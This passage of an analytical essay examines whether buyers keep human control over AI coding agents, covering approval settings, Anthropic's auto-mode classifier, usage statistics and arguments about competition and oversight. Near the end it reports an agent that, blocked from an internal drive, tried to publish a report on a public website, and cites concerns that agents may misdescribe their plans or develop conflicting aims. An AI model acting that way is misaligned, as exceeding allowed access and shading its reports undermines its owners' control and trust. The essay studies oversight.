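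Mindell's examples also came from work where customers had little say. The law requires two pilots in an airliner, and NASA was not choosing among spacecraft already on the market. Undersea explorers often change their plans when they find something, whereas a taxi passenger usually wants to go to one address. When Mindell made his claim, driverless metros had been running for more than thirty years, and Rio Tinto already had driverless trucks in its mines. Both had people in control rooms, but neither had moved towards returning a driver to each vehicle.

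Private buyers have had little chance to prove him wrong. Tesla has invited selected customers to buy a Cybercab for $29,990 plus a compulsory subscription of $299 a month, with deliveries planned for December 2026 and centred on Austin, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). The subscription costs three times as much as supervised FSD. In October, Dow (2026) argued in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that buyers would not be able to use the car at all.

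Federal regulators were also investigating the Cybercab and had asked Tesla how it certified that a car without the usual controls met safety standards. Even if deliveries go ahead, owners cannot take over and drive the car outside the area where it can drive itself. Poor sales could mean that people want a steering wheel for trips outside that area, even if they would happily stop watching the road on all other trips.

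## AI agents and what the earlier record says about them, 2023 to 2026

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by running commands, editing files, sending messages or buying things. Programmers were the first to use agents in large numbers, and they can usually set the same program either to wait for their consent or to act without it. Auto-GPT, a free program that became popular in the spring of 2023, asked its user to authorise each step unless the user turned on "continuous mode".

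Agents are a better test of buyers' preferences than most earlier machines. An elevator owner had to buy new equipment to do without an operator, while a programmer can let an agent act without approval by changing a setting in seconds. For ordinary programming, no law requires a person to approve what the agent does. The test is imperfect because the companies selling agents choose the initial setting and publish most of the data on what users do.

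### The settings on sale

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, offers most of the available arrangements.

| Setting | What happens when the agent wants to act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Step approval | The agent waits for the user's consent | Users stop reading the requests |
| Allow rules | Commands on the user's list run at once | A broad rule can let almost anything through |
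| Auto mode | Software approves or blocks the action | The software can misjudge |
| Bypass | The action goes ahead | Nothing catches a mistake |
| Sandbox | The action goes ahead inside an isolated workspace | The user has to set up each new kind of access |

A sandbox is a hard limit, like the fence around an industrial robot. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", and calls skipping all permission prompts unsafe in most situations. An owner can also limit an agent's access by giving it a login that can read but not change a database, or a payment card with $50 on it. These limits work with any approval setting.

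In Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, software decides whether to approve the agent's actions. When the agent proposes an action, the user's rules apply first. A classifier (a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) then looks for anything irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks the action, the agent tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to step approval. Addy Osmani writes in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature that passes the final decision to a separate reviewing agent.

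An elevator's interlock only has to detect whether a door is closed, while the classifier has to judge whether an unfamiliar command is dangerous, and it is sometimes wrong.

### How approval changes with experience

The most detailed figures on these settings come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). At the time, Claude Code still asked for approval by default. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent.

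Part of this rise may be due to who keeps using the product. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have disliked interruptions from the start. Following the same people over time would show how much their preferences changed.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic thinks people stop approving every action and instead watch for trouble, which would be a move from step approval to supervised automation. That is plausible, since the most common reason for interrupting was to correct the agent or give it missing information. But 17 percent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing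 too much, which a user could notice without having watched it continuously.

Most turns are too short for the user to leave, with a median of about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between the autumn of 2025 and January 2026. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study from outside the companies that sell agents, also measures the time between human inputs. This measure doesn't show whether the user is watching the screen or has left the room.

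Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. About 80 percent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73 percent appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8 percent looked irreversible. Anthropic classified the actions using its own model, Claude, which sometimes labeled actions as involving a person when they did not. The true share involving a person is therefore probably below 73 percent, although some customers may have checked the work later, where Anthropic could not see it.

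People were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. This may be because complex tasks have many more steps, so approving every step takes much longer. Otherwise, we might expect more involvement on complex tasks if customers kept people mainly to catch mistakes.

### The new default

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97 percent of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off, and about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval.

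A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most of the commands were probably harmless. But users rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans for whole pieces of work. They seem to have kept using their judgement on decisions large enough to be worth thinking about.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six that auto mode had allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

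The testers were not working on their own code, and nothing they approved could hurt them, so a programmer with a company's database at stake would probably be more careful. But the testers also got worse during the session, rejecting about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Bainbridge described this kind of decline in attention in control rooms.

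Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and some may have chosen manual approval because the work was risky. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since an agent that can run for hours is more useful and does more of the work that Anthropic sells.

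Some companies had chosen auto mode before it became the default. Garner Health turned it on for all 550 of its employees. Gusto adopted it because constant approval requests were pushing its engineers to switch off the checks. Nuro uses it to run research agents overnight, and people review the finished work in the morning. These cases show how a buyer can drop approval of individual commands and still have a person approve the result. Anthropic picked these customers as examples, so they are not evidence of how common such decisions are.

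The change of default makes later usage figures harder to interpret. A new subscriber who never opens the settings now counts as a user of automatic approval, but would have counted as a user of step approval a year earlier. Anthropic initially kept auto mode optional for Enterprise customers, whose administrators can set it for everyone or disable it, so their decisions may be a better guide to preference, at least until their default changes too. In late October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other apps for individuals and teams.

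### Evidence from outside the sellers

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 percent said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. McKinsey is more independent than Anthropic on this subject, but it sells advice on adopting AI.

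The survey defines agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps by themselves. That includes both agents whose users approve every command and agents that run unattended all night, so the growth in use does not show which arrangement buyers prefer. One in five respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. A budget also limits an agent, but it restricts useful work as much as harmful work.

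Tinkoff and colleagues looked at the 6 percent of respondents who credited AI with at least 5 percent of their organisation's operating profit and described its effect as significant. Their organisations were more likely than others to have decided when a person must check the AI's output. This fits the view that human oversight helps a business, but a well-run company might both do well with AI and write clear rules, without one causing the other.

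The best independent evidence on what happens to supervision comes from a single software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 of the company's pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

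By the end of the period, the company was labelling about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-authored. The share that at least one person reviewed had fallen from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that an AI program reviewed had risen from about 19 to 84 percent. The share that received a human review with a written comment had fallen from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share that people approved without comment had stayed at about half.

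The total amount of human review still grew, because the number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early 2025 level. If the 89 percent share applied then, people reviewed 89 of every 100 changes in early 2025. For every 100 changes then, there were 310 by April 2026, and people reviewed about 211 of them, so the number they didn't review rose from 11 to about 99. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The company kept paying for human review but let most of the extra work go to software. Late in the period it also began letting software approve some changes automatically.

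He and his colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that engineers later reversed. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but counting reversals misses many defects, including those that appear months later. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on it, so most firms have probably moved more slowly. But its choice was close to free, since it set both the target and its own rules for review.

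### When the supplier decides

Buyers can only choose among the agents that suppliers release, and suppliers build some limits into those agents. For example, Anthropic designed the classifier in its auto mode never to approve sending a user's secrets outside. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

Auto mode also suspends any user rule broad enough to let almost any command run, although the rule applies again in other modes. Users with such a rule therefore get tighter checks if they accept the new default, and usage figures would not show whether they wanted the tighter checks.

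### The argument that control is good business

The best-known argument that buyers will want control is in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that poorly controlled AI doesn't make much business sense because it makes too many costly errors, and that experience in safety-critical industries supports this. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and controlling AI to become a growing part of everyone's job.

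According to a summary in Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), market incentives can favour safety in aviation and self-driving cars because it is clear who caused the harm and who is liable. In social media, where this is unclear, they can fail to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore do not claim that buyers everywhere will pay for control without help from the law.

Some of the earlier record supports them. Uber sold its self-driving business after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, and GM closed Cruise's taxi service after Cruise mishandled its response to a crash, while Waymo kept growing. Other causes contributed to both exits, but neither company found a way to profit from self-driving with a poor safety record.

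However, mandates are also most common in safety-critical industries. Airlines carry two pilots and American brokers check orders automatically because the law requires it. Before the rule for brokers, many traders chose to bypass their brokers' checks. A business can also fail to see in time that a control is in its financial interest. Knight Capital had strong financial reasons to connect a working limit to its order router and still did not.

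The argument also depends on what "control" means. A driverless metro is tightly controlled, although nobody drives the trains. If control includes automatic limits, the record fits the argument well but gives little reason to expect a person to watch each agent. If control requires a human supervisor, the metros, mine trucks and driverless taxis are evidence against the argument.

Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, compares the coming change to the Industrial Revolution, when machines took over physical work and people moved to other jobs. He predicts that most future tasks will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it, and that the change will take decades. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people could still work with their brains when machines replaced muscle, but it is unclear what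 work would be left for them if machines replaced brains too. The objection applies to supervision because checking an agent's work is mental work. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, software was taking over much of that checking.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, by the pseudonymous writer oliviahelens, says Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about how slowly jobs will change. But it also says that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did, and that this possibility matters more than the pace of job change. This is a reason to doubt that AI is a normal technology, but it doesn't settle whether buyers will pay for control.

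### The argument that competition removes the person

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argued that buyers would prefer systems that act on their own. He was answering a proposal to make AI safer by limiting it to giving advice. Holden Karnofsky, one of the people behind it, had compared such a "tool AI" to Google Maps, which suggests routes but leaves the driving to a person.

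Branwen's economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when one part of it becomes faster. If a person accounts for a fraction h of the time a job takes, and the machine's part becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Suppose an agent works on a job for 50 minutes and a person then spends 10 minutes checking the result. Removing the person would cut the total from 60 minutes to 50. If a new agent works ten times faster, the job takes 15 minutes with the check and 5 without it, so removing the person would make it three times faster. The temptation to remove the person therefore grows as the agent gets faster, even if the person is as useful as before.

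Something similar happened at the software company. AI-authored pull requests took about 20 percent longer than others to get from first human review to completion, and the company kept up by letting more changes skip human review. People still reviewed about two-thirds of the changes.

Gwern also gives cases where the person added less and less. In "advanced chess", where people and computers played as teams, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and later people mainly just prepared the openings. Narayanan replies in general terms that most tasks are not like chess. A chess computer can always search more positions, but progress in medical research, for example, depends on knowledge that nobody has yet and that faster thinking alone won't supply.

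Branwen's airliner example is weaker. He points out that human error causes most accidents and says it is unclear whether a pilot makes flights safer overall. But accident statistics include pilots' mistakes and omit most of the problems pilots correct, as well as the flights on which one pilot fell ill and the other landed safely.

His second argument is that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to spend on a problem and which experiment to run next, so it should learn more than a system that only receives data. It can also limit itself to answering questions, so it should never do worse than a tool. The development of language models only partly fits this argument. They learned much of what they know by predicting a fixed collection of text, and developers later added tools and practice at taking actions. A program can also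 choose its own training examples without having permission to spend its owner's money.

Gwern concedes that law, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but says "the pressure will always be there". More importantly, his speed argument applies much more to human approval than to limits. Trading firms gave up human approval of each order, but their orders still pass through automatic checks, which are much faster. A sandbox also adds little delay once set up. Competition on speed can explain why users stop approving each step, but it doesn't imply that they will drop every limit.

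Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection will act on AI systems. Selection needs variation, a way of passing traits on, and differences in how well the variants spread, and he expected AI systems to meet these conditions as companies and armies copy whatever works best. In his account, those that hand more decisions to AI will gain on those that wait for people to decide, so selection will favour systems that replace people and acquire influence, even if few developers want that.

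In a simple model, whether firms that don't supervise their agents overtake those that do depends on how fast each group grows and how often accidents destroy the unsupervised firms. Suppose supervised firms produce 90 percent of an industry's output and grow 5 percent a year, while unsupervised firms produce 10 percent and grow 20 percent a year. After 20 years, the unsupervised firms produce about 62 percent of the output. If each unsupervised firm also has a 15 percent chance every year of an accident that destroys it, the group's expected growth factor falls to 1.20 × 0.85 = 1.02, or 2 percent a year, and its share of output shrinks. The two groups grow equally fast when the yearly chance of ruin is 12.5 percent.

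The model helps show where Hendrycks disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor. Competition favours control if accidents are common and ruin the firms that cause them, but it favours the firms that take the risk if accidents are rare or the people harmed cannot make the firm pay. Liability rules and insurance can move a firm from one situation to the other. Regulators can also stop a business before an accident ruins it, as California did when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

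Another reply to Hendrycks is that buyers can select for the traits they want, as people did with dogs. This works for traits a buyer can see, such as how often an agent asks questions. It works less well for traits that show up only in unusual situations, because an agent with a hidden fault would sell as well as one without it until the fault appeared.

### What earlier buyers were never offered

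Engineers built nearly all the earlier machines, such as elevators, for narrow tasks, so buyers seldom had the option of an open-ended version. Their purchases are therefore weak evidence that they preferred machines limited to such tasks.

The bounds also took little away from those buyers. An elevator confined to its shaft and a train confined to its track still did what landlords and metros needed. Much of an AI agent's value comes from handling whatever comes up, so limiting its tasks removes something the buyer may want. The maintenance a sandbox needs is a small example of the burden such limits impose.

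Cars are the closest earlier case because buyers faced a trade-off between where a system worked and how much supervision it needed. Far more people bought Tesla's system, which works on most roads but needs constant watching, than the Mercedes system, which let drivers look away in a few places. Price and availability explain much of the difference, but the comparison still suggests that some buyers will supervise a machine if it does more. Users of AI agents may not face the same trade-off, since they can change a setting to let an agent do a wide range of tasks without supervision.

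The earlier record is more useful on supervision, because the limits of human attention do not depend on how many tasks the machine can do. A person who sees hundreds of harmless requests will tend to miss the dangerous one, whether the requests come from a trading screen or a coding agent. The cost of the human supervisor also matters in both cases. Programmers have also repeated a pattern from earlier machines, but much faster. They stopped approving individual steps where approval was slow and seldom changed anything, and automatic checks replaced some of that work. People still handled exceptions and inspected results, much as Mindell expected.

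That change was faster than the earlier ones. AT&T took nearly 60 years to convert all its exchanges after converting the first, while Anthropic announced its new default one week before it took effect. A supplier can change the behaviour of many customers' agents before anyone has had time to learn from the results, so the slow pace of earlier automation is a poor guide to how long step approval will last.

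The record contains much less evidence about goals. The machines in it caused harm because a part failed, a sensor was wrong, or someone gave a bad instruction. The algorithm that sold 75,000 futures contracts in May 2010 did what its owner had set it to do. A caged robot repeats its movements, whereas an AI agent often looks for another way to finish the job when something blocks it. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent with an ordinary task could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public website, a method its owner had not anticipated. Auto mode stopped it.

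This makes limits harder to write. A fence works against a robot because the designer knows how far the arm can reach. An agent's owner has to either anticipate what it might try or allow only a short list of actions, which makes it less useful. Supervision also changes, because a person approving an agent's plan may rely on the agent's own description of it, whereas a person watching a train can see where it is going. Gwern cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that such a description might leave out the drawback that matters most to the person reading it.

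People also disagree about whether agents will develop aims that conflict with their owners'. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, and that companies build agents anyway because it makes business sense and users want them. This argument and Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about business could both be true. Customers may want agents that act without waiting and stay within their instructions, but a seller may be able to supply only the first of these qualities.

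The elevators, trains and trading programs in the record do not show what buyers do when a machine is useful but pursues something they did not ask for.
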